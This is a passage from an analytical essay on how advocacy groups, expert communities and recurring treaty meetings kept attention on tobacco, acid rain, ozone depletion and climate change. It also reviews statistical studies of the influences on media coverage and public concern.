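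In 1981 the campaigners turned to city councils, because a company could outspend them more easily in one statewide vote than in dozens of towns at once. Staff wrote a model law that any council could copy, and more than 30 Californian communities passed smoking laws in 1985. The group went national the next year, when the Surgeon General's report on second-hand smoke gave councils elsewhere a reason to act and the model law was already available to them. The group also campaigned for the ban on smoking on American domestic flights, which Congress completed in 1989, and it was the only advocacy group described in the Congressional Record as "particularly active".

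The industry responded by promoting weak state laws that barred towns from passing stricter ones. By 1996 it was doing this in more than 20 states. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights (2026) reports that 37.2 per cent of Americans are still exposed to second-hand smoke.

Minnesota fared differently because its health groups relaxed after winning. In 1985 the state used part of a cigarette tax to fund the country's first statewide paid anti-smoking campaign. The Tobacco Institute called the plan "a revolutionary attack on our industry". It shifted the argument from health to taxes and government intrusion, promoted its own youth programme, and recruited grocers and trade unions in the districts of leading legislators. The industry's lobbying spending in the state rose from about $63,000 a year in the early 1980s to $230,000 a year between 1987 and 1992.

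The legislature cut the campaign's budget in 1990, and a new governor abolished the campaign three years later, citing a budget crisis although the state had large reserves. According to the National Cancer Institute, health groups did not challenge him, and the state health department seemed unwilling to fight for the programme. Cigarette consumption per person in Minnesota had fallen by 26 per cent while the programme ran. It rose by 3.1 per cent over the next few years, while the national rate fell.

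### Campaigning with large grants

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had money from the start. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, and the American Cancer Society planned to spend $30 million on it over five years (Lawton, 1996, *Center To Target Tobacco Use by Youths*). The campaign pressed for federal regulation of tobacco from its founding, and Congress passed a law in 2009 after several bills had failed (Bridgespan Group, 2025, *The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids*). Some health advocates thought the law conceded too much to Philip Morris, which supported it.

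A smaller case in Denver better illustrates the routine work. The mayor vetoed a ban on flavoured tobacco in 2021. Campaign staff helped assemble a coalition of more than 100 local organisations, and the council passed a new ban by 11 votes to 1 in December 2024. Tobacco and e-cigarette interests then collected enough signatures to force a referendum, in which a group that had disbanded after the council vote could not have defended the law. Voters kept the ban by 70 per cent to 30 in November 2025, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Annual Report* (2025).

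Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, has paid for similar work abroad. He has given $1.6 billion since 2005, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies, mostly for campaigns in poorer countries. In Mexico, lawyers from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which Bloomberg supports, helped defend tobacco rules against more than 2,000 lawsuits, and the Supreme Court upheld the smoke-free law. Bloomberg's giving averages about $80 million a year, whereas the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids estimates that the industry spends tens of billions of dollars a year on marketing worldwide.

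### The Canadian Coalition on Acid Rain

Canadian politicians came up with the idea for the acid rain lobby in Washington. In October 1980, two weeks before Ronald Reagan won the US presidency, environment minister John Roberts helped recruit Adèle Hurley, a 26-year-old legislative researcher. Canadian ministers could not openly attack an American president, so they wanted an outside group to "keep the issue of acid rain alive", according to Corporate Knights magazine. Hurley and Michael Perley founded the Canadian Coalition on Acid Rain in 1981, with offices in Toronto and Washington.

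Hurley describes the work in Corporate Knights' *Who stopped the (acid) rain?*. She read the congressional record every morning, attended hearings during the day and visited congressional staff at about six in the evening, when their bosses had left for receptions. She talked to each office about damage in its own district and spent most of her time on undecided members. Staff checked her facts, and after several years without finding a mistake, they came to rely on her for updates. The coalition also organised wealthy Midwestern Republicans who owned holiday cottages on Ontario's lakes, downwind of power stations in their home states.

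Funding was a constant problem for the coalition. The Canadian government had contributed $350,000 by 1982, according to Smith in *Brian Mulroney's Personal Diplomacy*, but American law on foreign agents meant the coalition needed private money for its work in Washington. Its partner organisations gave $3 million over ten years. In 1988 Canada's environment minister threatened to withdraw government support unless the coalition stopped criticising the prime minister, Brian Mulroney.

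Four days after President Bush signed the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, the coalition held a farewell party in Toronto and charged its supporters admission. It could close because the permit system would keep running without it.

### Rival coalitions

The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework to explain disputes like this one, which last a decade or more. They argue that the people who work on a policy form a few rival coalitions, each held together by shared beliefs. A coalition includes legislators, officials, scientists and journalists as well as campaigners.

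A coalition's members hold beliefs at three levels. Deep core beliefs are basic values, such as how far the state should restrict business, and hardly ever change. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one subject, for example whether the federal government should force power stations to cut sulphur. Secondary beliefs concern the means, such as which technology to use, and are the easiest to give up. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith therefore expected evidence to change mainly secondary beliefs. A major policy change normally needs a shock from outside the field, such as an election, and a coalition ready to exploit it.

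In the acid rain dispute, the Canadian coalition, American environmental groups, New England legislators and many scientists wanted deep cuts in emissions. Power companies, coal producers, miners, Midwestern legislators and the Reagan administration opposed them. Neither side gave way for eight years. Then Bush's election and a change of Senate majority leader put supporters of controls in charge of the White House and the Senate's agenda.

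The supporters were flexible about how power companies cut sulphur pollution. The Canadian coalition had told Congress that the companies could burn cleaner coal, switch fuels or install equipment to remove sulphur from their chimney gases, and Bush's permit trading left that choice to them. The framework fits the case well, including its timing, but it allows for so many kinds of outside shock that few cases could contradict it. It also cannot separate Hurley's influence from that of her allies.

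### Ozone and climate

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American group of environmental lawyers and scientists, began in 1970 with money from the Ford Foundation and now spends well over $100 million a year. Its clearest contribution on ozone was a 1984 lawsuit against the Environmental Protection Agency. The Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. The agency had proposed further limits on CFCs in 1980, but the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse. The lawsuit led to a settlement that required the agency to make a final decision on new rules by November 1987.

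NRDC had created a deadline at a time when the press had largely lost interest in ozone. The Montreal talks ended two months before the deadline, so American manufacturers negotiated knowing they might soon face new rules at home. This gave them another reason to want a treaty that also bound their European competitors.

Environmental groups founded the Climate Action Network in 1989 to coordinate their work on climate change. It now has more than 1,000 member organisations, though its international secretariat runs on only a few million dollars a year. During UN climate talks it publishes a daily newsletter, *ECO*, which many delegates read to find out what other governments are doing. Michele Betsill, who studied the Kyoto negotiations, concluded that environmental groups influenced the course of the talks but had little effect on the treaty's text.

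American business groups founded the Global Climate Coalition in the same year. Its members included oil companies, carmakers, power companies and the main manufacturers' association. Its staff and consultants attended the UN talks, commented on IPCC drafts, briefed reporters and supplied Congress with estimates of what emission cuts would cost. In 1996 the coalition accused Benjamin Santer, a lead author of an IPCC chapter, of improperly removing statements of doubt. Santer had revised the chapter in response to reviewers, as the IPCC's rules required. The coalition's scientific advisers had written in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied".

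The coalition's budget was $1.68 million in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, but its side spent far more than that. Industry groups, including the coalition, also backed a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty. The campaign started in September, two months after the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries, so it cannot explain the vote, though earlier lobbying may have contributed. From 2000 to 2016, fossil fuel, power and transport companies outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms by about ten to one on climate lobbying in Washington, according to the sociologist Robert Brulle.

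BP, Shell, Ford and other members left the coalition from 1997, partly to protect their reputations. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. State Department officials preparing to meet the coalition that June wrote that he had done so partly because of the coalition's input. The coalition closed in early 2002 and, like the Canadian acid rain group, said it had achieved its purpose.

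### Who deserves the credit?

The State Department note may have been meant to flatter visitors, but it is still more direct evidence of influence than most claims have. Smith gives Mulroney's friendships with Reagan and Bush much of the credit for the acid rain agreement, but also quotes an American environmental lawyer, David Hawkins, who thought the friendships had set the cause back by years. In his view, the presidents gave Mulroney small concessions that let opponents in Washington say the government was already acting.

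Funders have the same difficulty. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent nearly $700 million on tobacco control between 1991 and 2009, according to Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013). The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (2011) reports that the independent evaluators it commissioned could not divide the results among the leading funders and advocates, so they assessed the group as a whole. Bloomberg Philanthropies estimates that laws its partners worked on have saved 35.2 million lives. Even if that estimate is right, some governments would have passed the laws anyway.

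Campaigns that stopped are better evidence of whether campaigning works than campaigns that succeeded. Smoking rose after the broadcast messages ended in 1971. It also rose in Minnesota after a campaign there ended in 1993, while it fell elsewhere. Both increases are what one would expect if the campaigns had been working. However, neither case was a controlled experiment, and both are evidence about advertising and smoking rates more than about political attention.

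### Who decides which problems get campaigners?

Most of these organisations depended on a few patrons.

| Organisation | Active | Money | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco Industry Research Committee and successor | 1954–1998 | About $282 million in research grants | Cigarette companies |
| NRDC | 1970– | Well over $100 million a year now | Ford Foundation at first, later many donors |
| Canadian Coalition on Acid Rain | 1981–1990 | $3 million from partners over ten years | Member groups, cottage owners, Canadian government |
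| Climate Action Network | 1989– | A few million dollars a year | Foundations, governments, member groups |
| Global Climate Coalition | 1989–2002 | $1.68 million in 1997 | Member companies and trade associations |
| Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids | 1996– | $48 million spent in 2024–25 | Foundations |

Critics object that patrons then choose which harms get attention, and they are partly right. Strong evidence against smoking existed for a generation before the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation took up the issue in 1991. The campaign against acid rain could pay for a lobbyist because many of the people with cottages on the threatened lakes worked in Toronto's financial district. A slow harm that falls on poorer people, or on nobody in particular, has no such donors.

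Patrons can also influence how campaigners describe a problem. Bridgespan calls smoking by children a "politically palatable" way to raise the wider subject, though most people dying from tobacco were adults. Grants made up 91 per cent of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' income in 2024–25, and donors had restricted the use of about three-quarters of its net assets. An article in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, accuses Bloomberg of steering global tobacco policy away from e-cigarettes and other substitutes for smoking. The article is one-sided, but a donor this large does have unusual power over which remedies are considered.

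Some opponents also object to campaigners taking government money. The Consumer Choice Center (2026), itself a lobby group, complains of "circular lobbying" in Canada, where governments fund organisations that then press them for new policies. The 1988 threat to the acid rain coalition suggests that government money can also make campaigners quieter. Opponents now target foreign money too. In December 2025 a group of US state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to investigate climate groups under the foreign agents law. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), they allege that the groups serve Chinese interests, though no court has found that they do.

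Industry-funded groups are just as vulnerable when they lose a major funder. Philip Morris International funded a research foundation, now called Global Action to End Smoking, which stopped accepting tobacco money in 2023. It has found no major new donor and relies mainly on returns from the earlier tobacco money, according to Expose Tobacco's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it’s Shrinking* (2026), a report from a campaign that Bloomberg funds. The foundation received $5,821 in new contributions in 2025.

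## How did experts and scheduled meetings keep work going without public pressure?

Some of the largest cuts in pollution came after public alarm had passed, when campaign groups find it hard to raise money. European governments signed a demanding sulphur agreement in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl had pushed dying forests out of the German headlines. In 2007 governments agreed to phase out a family of refrigerants earlier than planned, though few voters had heard of them. In both cases specialists had kept working on the problem, and officials had met about it every year under a treaty.

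### How experts gain influence

The political scientist Peter Haas called such specialists an epistemic community. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a journal issue on the idea, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests of good evidence, and a preferred kind of policy. The ozone experts wanted to protect people from ultraviolet light, thought that chlorine from CFCs was destroying ozone, relied on the same models and measurements, and favoured limits on CFCs. Members of a trade association also want a common policy, but a commercial interest unites them and they need not agree about the evidence.

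In Haas's account, experts gain influence when officials don't understand a problem well enough to tell where their own country's interests lie, and so ask for advice. The experts' interpretation of the problem reflects their shared beliefs as well as data. Some experts then take posts in ministries or treaty secretariats, where their views become part of the routine. This last step matters most for a slow-moving problem because, Haas argued, institutions built this way can keep countries cooperating even after the powerful states behind an agreement can no longer make others follow it.

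His main environmental example was ozone. For *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) drew on more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the UN Environment Programme has its headquarters. A chart of the network, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists the scientists Sherwood Rowland, Mario Molina and Joseph Farman and two American diplomats, John Negroponte and Richard Benedick. Haas concluded that the network affected the timing and strictness of the controls. Its greatest success was influencing the US government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because other governments and companies then had to respond to their actions.

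In the early 1980s, six separate ozone assessments were in circulation, and opponents of regulation could cite the differences between them. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002) reports that Robert Watson of NASA said he had worked to replace them with a single international assessment. The first such assessment came out in 1986, the year before the Montreal Protocol.

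### European sulphur cuts after the alarm

The ozone hole was in the news while governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, so public pressure may explain part of that result. European acid rain policy in the 1990s is a better test of what experts can do without it.

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution committed governments on both sides of the Cold War to share data and keep meeting, but it set no limits on emissions. Modellers estimated where each country's sulphur landed and put the results in tables that AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* calls source-receptor matrices.

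Twenty-one countries signed the Helsinki Protocol in 1985, promising to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, to 30 per cent below 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign. All the countries that joined met the target. A flat percentage was easy to understand and looked fair, but it took no account of how much acid different soils and lakes could neutralise. Some governments had also promised little more than they already planned to do.

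Critical loads, the amounts of sulphur that soils and lakes could tolerate, offered a better basis for the next agreement. Scientists in each country mapped their own critical loads using a common method, and a centre in the Netherlands combined the maps. Governments were therefore negotiating over figures that their own experts had helped to produce. The maps showed that deposition in much of northern and central Europe was so far above the critical load that no affordable programme could bring it down to that level within a decade. The negotiators decided to close only part of the gap.

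Suppose that 20 kilograms of sulphur fall on each hectare of a district every year and that its critical load is 5. The excess is 15. If governments agree to close 60 per cent of the gap, the target is:

20 − 0.6 × (20 − 5) = 11

The district would still receive more than twice what it can tolerate, so damage would continue, but more slowly. The rule assigns the largest reductions to the places where the excess is greatest, which a flat percentage cannot do.

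Deciding who should make the cuts was harder, because sulphur from a dozen countries may fall on one lake. The negotiators used a computer model called RAINS, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded the institute in 1972, and scientists from both blocs worked there. The environment ministers of the Netherlands and Poland, which were then in opposing military alliances, wrote the July 1989 foreword to the report *The RAINS Model of Acidification*.

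RAINS could estimate the damage from any set of national emissions. For the 1994 talks its operators ran it in "optimization mode", according to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*. They started from the deposition targets and asked for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet them. In simplified form, the model looked for the emissions Eᵢ of each country i that

minimise Σ Cᵢ(Eᵢ), subject to Σ tᵢⱼEᵢ + bⱼ ≤ Tⱼ for every grid square j

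Here Cᵢ is country i's cost of cutting its emissions to Eᵢ, tᵢⱼ is the share of its sulphur that lands in square j, bⱼ is background sulphur that no country's cuts can remove, and Tⱼ is the target, such as the 11 in the example.

To reach that target, deposition has to fall by 9. Suppose removing 1,000 tonnes of sulphur in country A costs $300,000 and lowers deposition in the district by 0.3. In country B it costs $200,000, but the wind carries most of B's pollution elsewhere, so deposition falls by only 0.1. Lowering deposition by 1 therefore costs $1 million in A and $2 million in B. The cheapest plan would start with A, even though removing a tonne costs more there.

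The Oslo Protocol of 1994 accordingly set a different cut in sulphur emissions for each country. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 83 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain by 35 per cent. Governments still bargained over the model's results. Britain accepted an 80 per cent cut but secured a deadline of 2010.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* describes RAINS as the first computer model at the centre of negotiations for a major environmental agreement, and says a later agreement on several pollutants could not have been negotiated without such a model. The institute is praising its own work, but the second claim is plausible, since no delegation could have traced so many pollutants between so many countries by hand. The model's effect on air quality is harder to determine. European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80 per cent since their peak, but the collapse of heavy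 industry in Eastern Europe, the switch to natural gas and EU law all contributed.

The institution has lasted, as Haas would have expected. Governments signed a wider agreement at Gothenburg in 1999 and revised it in 2012, both times using IIASA's methods. IIASA is still the convention's official modelling centre and regularly prepares reports for the negotiators, according to its *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*.

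### Objections to Haas

Haas's critics accept that experts mattered but disagree with him about how. Karen Litfin studied the ozone talks and found that many scientists were reluctant to recommend any policy. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, a chapter that reviews this debate, describes her argument that once scientists publish a finding, anyone can use it, so influence passes to the "knowledge brokers" who interpret research for policymakers. In the ozone case these included officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who turned uncertain model results into forecasts of skin cancer. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Haas counted sympathetic officials as members of the community. Litfin's point still matters in practice, because a field can have plenty of agreed research and no influence if nobody in government has the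 job of interpreting it for policymakers.

Maarten Hajer, who compared acid rain policy in Britain and the Netherlands, also found rival groups competing to define the problem. Officials began to describe a clean environment and economic growth as going together, but the main remedy was still to fit equipment to existing chimneys.

Grundmann disputes that an epistemic community decided the ozone case. Before the joint assessments there was no real consensus, and many colleagues regarded Rowland as an extremist for demanding a ban on CFC spray cans. In Grundmann's view, a few outspoken scientists won the argument in public, with help from American diplomats and environmental groups. The Americans campaigned so effectively in Britain that the British government asked the State Department in April 1987 to restrain them. But press interest was uneven. In the weeks before the Montreal agreement,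 the *New York Times* alone ran eight articles on ozone, while the German press ran two. Grundmann's account explains the signing of the first treaty well but is less convincing about the later tightening, which continued when few reporters were following it.

Falkner (2005) gives business more credit than Haas does. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner argues that ozone depletion lent itself to a technological solution, which gave the companies able to develop substitutes a central role. This is consistent with Haas's own finding about DuPont.

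Another difficulty is that researchers have mostly studied networks that succeeded. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that much of the research is single case studies of scientists. Löblová (2016), in *Halted Diffusion*, instead used 77 interviews to compare a success with a failure. Experts in both Poland and the Czech Republic wanted an agency to judge whether new medical treatments were worth their cost. Both groups held conferences, trained officials and got a leading member into the health ministry. Poland's health minister set up an agency in September 2005, and it survived a change of government the next month. The Czech government fell in June 2013, while officials were still designing the Czech agency. The agency was no longer a priority under the next ministers, though they were not hostile to it, and several of the experts lost their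 access.

Löblová concluded that experts need decision-makers who want their advice. Officials can be uncertain for years without asking anyone, although Haas had assumed that uncertainty would create this demand. In *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, Löblová (2018) adds that experts who fail tend to blame their own communication and explain themselves again. Better explanations will not help if the officials had no reason to listen.

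Governments can also take control of the experts. Climate change had an active expert network in the 1980s. In 1985, 89 people from 29 countries met at a conference in Villach, Austria, and an advisory group of seven experts followed. Participants at a 1987 workshop suggested holding warming to 0.1 degrees per decade and calculated the emission cuts this might require. The US Energy Department criticised the Villach conclusions because no government officials had taken part. The United States then proposed an intergovernmental body, which became the IPCC.

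Haas regards the IPCC as an attempt by governments to regain control over scientists who had moved too fast. Benedick had recommended such a body in 1987. He recalled that some of its supporters were officials who had recently tried to remove him as chief ozone negotiator, and that they hoped it would give governments more control over the science. He backed it because he expected the science to persuade governments instead. So far governments have accepted most of the science but not the cuts judged necessary at the 1987 workshop.

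### Montreal's adjustment procedure

A treaty meeting can create some of the demand that Löblová found missing. Officials who must attend a meeting in November need a position by October, and they ask specialists to help them write it, whether or not the subject is in the news.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year and can change the controls in two ways. An amendment adds new chemicals or duties, but it binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. An adjustment makes the limits on a listed chemical stricter. Governments try to agree on it by consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt it if that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party about six months after formal notice without new ratification, so no parliament can delay it. Governments have always agreed on adjustments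 by consensus, but the possibility of a vote gives a small group of objectors a reason to compromise.

HCFC-22, a gas used in air conditioners, shows how the procedure works over time. It damages ozone much less than CFCs, so governments at first treated it and related gases as temporary replacements.

| Decision | Richer countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1990, London: non-binding resolution | End use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible | No limit |
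| 1992, Copenhagen: amendment | Freeze from 1996, end by 2030 | No limit yet |
| 1995, Vienna: adjustment | Lower ceiling | Freeze from 2016, end by 2040 |
| 2007, Montreal: adjustment | Cut of 75 per cent by 2010, end by 2020 except for servicing old equipment | Freeze from 2013, end by 2030 except for servicing |

The 2007 decision brought the main deadline for developing countries forward by ten years and took effect in May 2008, eight months after the meeting. According to a timeline from Bass Connections, a Duke University programme, the reason for the change was the gases' effect on the climate as well as on ozone. Developing countries are still working through the schedule, which required a 67.5 per cent cut in 2025.

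Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, call this approach "start and strengthen". Governments accept a modest first limit, industry develops substitutes because it expects stricter limits, and the substitutes make those limits cheaper to adopt. Several contributors to the issue had worked on the treaty, so they were inclined to admire it, but the history of HCFC-22 supports their account. The method depends on industry finding substitutes, without which the yearly meetings could have tightened the limits much less.

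### The Kigali amendment

Companies that gave up CFCs and HCFCs often switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and the United States, Canada and Mexico made a similar proposal. India, China and others objected that a gas harmless to ozone belonged under the climate convention. They blocked formal negotiations for several years, but supporters reintroduced their proposals at each yearly meeting.

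The opposition gradually weakened. The treaty's technical experts reported on possible substitutes, and its fund had long paid developing countries' conversion costs. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs. American chemical companies supported controls, partly because they held patents on the next generation of refrigerants. In Kigali in October 2016, the parties agreed that richer countries would cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80 per cent, while India, Pakistan and several Gulf states have slightly longer.

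The Kigali Amendment could avoid up to half a degree of warming by 2100, a large effect for a measure with no mass movement behind it. The Paris conference ten months earlier had drawn far more attention. Low attention may have helped in the US Senate, which approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, a margin that supporters of a prominent climate treaty could not have expected. But political leaders also worked on the deal alongside specialists. Two presidents had intervened, and the US secretary of state, John Kerry, flew in for the final talks.

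### Climate pledges and tobacco conferences

Governments in the climate convention have also held a conference every year since 1995, except in 2020, when the pandemic delayed it. Under the Paris Agreement, every five years each country submits a new pledge, which should go further than its last. Countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. Almost every decision needs consensus, because oil exporters objected to a voting rule in the 1990s and governments have never agreed on one.

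The five-year schedule puts some pressure on governments. Fewer than 20 of the 195 parties submitted their new pledges by the February 2025 deadline, but well over 100 had by the end of that year's conference in November. Many governments evidently worried more about arriving at the conference without a pledge than about submitting one late. The pledges would lower global emissions in 2035 by only about an eighth from 2019 levels, far less than the 1.5-degree limit requires.

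The tobacco convention's 183 parties normally meet every two years. At these conferences they have agreed on detailed guidelines, such as those for keeping the industry out of health policy, and a separate treaty on smuggling. In Geneva in November 2025 they adopted decisions on the industry's legal liability and on the environmental harm from cigarettes. They again failed to agree on how to treat e-cigarettes and other new nicotine products, and left the subject for the next conference.

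Health ministries use the guidelines to draft laws and to defend them when companies challenge them in court. The convention's effect on smoking is less clear. In 2019 Steven Hoffman and colleagues compared cigarette consumption in 71 countries before and after governments adopted it, and found no sign that the global decline had sped up. Consumption fell faster than expected in richer countries but rose in poorer ones, where the industry was expanding. The convention may have prevented a larger rise there, but the comparison can't show whether it did.

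### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the UN climate convention and the IPCC. The country's second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which he had started a year earlier, became final the same month. No other country had moved to leave the climate convention. Withdrawal from it takes effect a year after formal notice, and lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin without a new Senate vote.

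The meetings have continued, although the November 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, was the first without an official American delegation. The other governments still reached an agreement, which called for the money that helps poorer countries adapt to be tripled by 2035. More than 80 countries wanted a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but others refused, and the final text did not mention fossil fuels. The governments also settled a dispute over who would run the 2026 meeting by agreeing that Turkey would host it and Australia would lead the negotiations.

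This supports Haas's claim that cooperation can outlast a powerful state's backing, but only for the meetings themselves. The United States had been responsible for about a fifth of the climate secretariat's core budget, and Michael Bloomberg promised to cover the gap. But other governments have less reason to make demanding promises when the second-largest emitter makes none.

Trump's list did not include the Montreal Protocol. American companies sell the substitutes that the treaty requires, and if the United States left, they would face the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. The climate convention gives a reluctant government no comparable reason to stay.

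### When meetings become ritual

About 4,000 people attended the first UN climate conference, in Berlin, and more than 80,000 registered for the one in Dubai in 2023. In November 2024 a group that included Ban Ki-moon, a former UN secretary-general, and Christiana Figueres, a former head of the UN climate convention, wrote that the conferences were "no longer fit for purpose". They asked for smaller, more frequent meetings to check whether governments were keeping their promises, and for rules to exclude hosts who did not support a move away from fossil fuels.

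Defenders reply that the conferences give small island states an audience they would otherwise lack, and that projected warming has fallen since 2015. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain much of that fall, but government targets helped create the early market for them, so the effects of lower prices and government targets are hard to separate.

Whether a meeting has become a ritual depends more on what happens if the delegates fail to agree than on its size. If an ozone meeting ends without agreement, the existing limits still become stricter on the dates already set, and a government that wants to stop this has to persuade the others to change the schedule. At a climate conference, each country is left with the pledge it chose for itself if the talks fail, so a government that wants delay only has to keep objecting.

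## Which influences matter most when they are tested together?

Case histories rarely separate the effects of different influences, because several were usually at work at once. In the summer of 1988, for example, Americans experienced a drought and heard about James Hansen's testimony and a climate conference in Toronto, all within a few weeks. Statistical studies can separate these effects better by following attention over many years and estimating the effect of each influence while holding the others constant. Three such studies deal with climate change, but they measure different outcomes, none of which is legislation. The difference matters because an influence that increases newspaper coverage may do little to raise public concern.

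### The American press and Congress

Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011), in *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005*, tested Kingdon's account of how officials learn about problems. For indicators, they used the concentration of carbon dioxide and the US Climate Extremes Index, which combines unusual temperatures, droughts and rainfall. They used high-profile international events for focusing events and the output of climate science for feedback. They measured press attention by articles in the *New York Times*.

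Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each series from its own recent past and the recent past of the others. In simplified form, the equation for Congress is:

C(t) = a + b·C(t−1) + c·N(t−1) + d·X(t−1) + error

Here C is attention in Congress, N is news coverage, X is an outside influence such as the carbon dioxide level, and t−1 means the previous period. If c is clearly above zero, news coverage helps predict attention in Congress beyond what Congress's own earlier attention predicts. A matching equation for N tests whether Congress also influences the press.

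Liu and colleagues found that indicators, international events and science all generally raised attention, but their effects differed between the press and Congress. The result supports Kingdon, but carbon dioxide rose every year, so its effect is hard to distinguish from that of anything else that grew between 1969 and 2005, such as the number of climate campaigners. An unmeasured influence could also have affected both the press and Congress.

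### Monthly coverage in three countries

Schäfer and colleagues looked more closely at Australia, Germany and India, three of their 27 countries. For each, they tried to explain monthly changes in the share of newspaper articles about climate change over at least 150 months. The possible influences they tested included damage from extreme weather, UN conferences, IPCC reports, films, parliamentary debates, research papers, and press releases from campaign groups and energy companies.

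These influences are measured in different units, such as days of conferences and numbers of press releases, so the researchers reported standardised effects to compare them. A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies. A standardised effect of 0.3 for press releases means that when their number rises by one standard deviation, coverage rises by 0.3 of its own standard deviation, if nothing else changes.

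| Influence on coverage | Australia | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate conferences | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| International campaign groups' press releases | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Domestic parliamentary activity, a month later | 0.26 | 0.19 | No clear effect |
| Extreme weather at home | No clear effect | 0.31 | No clear effect |
| IPCC reports, a month later | No clear effect | 0.18 | No clear effect |
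| Scientific papers | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Only conferences and international campaign groups had a clear effect in all three countries. Press releases from energy companies had no clear effect in any of them. The weather result for Germany probably comes from a single disaster, the Elbe river flood of August 2002.

The conference result is fairly secure, because governments fix the dates long in advance and newspaper coverage cannot influence them. The press release result is harder to interpret, since Greenpeace and WWF, the groups counted, may publish more when journalists are already interested. In India, releases also predicted more coverage the following month, with an effect of 0.23, which is better evidence that the campaigners prompted the coverage.

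The figures for IPCC reports are low partly because the reports are rare. If a conference and a report each raised coverage by the same amount in the month they occurred, and 150 months contained twelve conferences and three reports, conferences would explain more of the variation in coverage and their standardised effect would be about twice as large. Weekly figures for nine German newspapers from 1990 to 2021 suggest that a single report matters. A UN conference raised the weekly share of climate articles by a combined 2.6 percentage points over five weeks, and an IPCC report raised it by a combined 1.1 points over two weeks.

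A more serious limit for understanding slow-moving problems is that Schäfer and colleagues removed the long-term trend before estimating the effects, as their method requires. Their results explain why coverage was higher in one month than in the next, but not why it settled at a higher level after 2006. Scientific papers could have contributed to that rise without causing any monthly peaks. Even for the monthly changes, all the influences together explained only 27 per cent of the variation in India, 39 per cent in Australia and 44 per cent in Germany.

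### Public concern

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. They needed an index because pollsters ask about climate change irregularly and in different words. They compared the index with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, politicians' statements and votes, campaigning on both sides, and the state of the economy.

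Politicians and the economy had the largest effects. The Journalist's Resource, a research digest for reporters, quotes the paper's finding that concern rose with Democratic statements in Congress calling for action and fell with Republican votes. Media coverage also mattered, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians and the economy. Extreme weather had no effect, and scientific information had very little. Campaigning generally had a weak effect, but Brulle and Jenkins describe one exception in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* raised concern strongly in the year after its release in May 2006, although the effect did not last.

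A follow-up, *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017), extended the series to 2013 and used a method that can trace indirect effects, such as a politician's speech that leads to news stories and then to concern. Politicians and the economy still mattered, but weather now had an effect, as did campaigning by the environmental movement. Scientific information had none. The added years include Hurricane Sandy and the American drought of 2012, which may explain the change, though the new method may also have contributed. Because the weather result reversed when three more years of data were added, it is weak evidence either way on whether weather matters.

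The economic result is also disputed. Research summarised by NCEL, an association of American environmental legislators, found that respondents' opinions between 2008 and 2011 tended to move with the voting record of their own representative in Congress. The researchers attributed the fall in concern during the recession more to politicians than to the economy.

Politicians therefore seem to be the strongest influence on American concern about the climate, but these findings don't explain why they speak about it. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that politicians responded to news stories and outside events. A conference or a report could therefore raise public concern indirectly, by giving politicians a reason to talk about the climate. The weak direct effect of science on the public is also little evidence about the influence of scientific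 assessments, whose main readers are officials.

### Were some problems simply easier?

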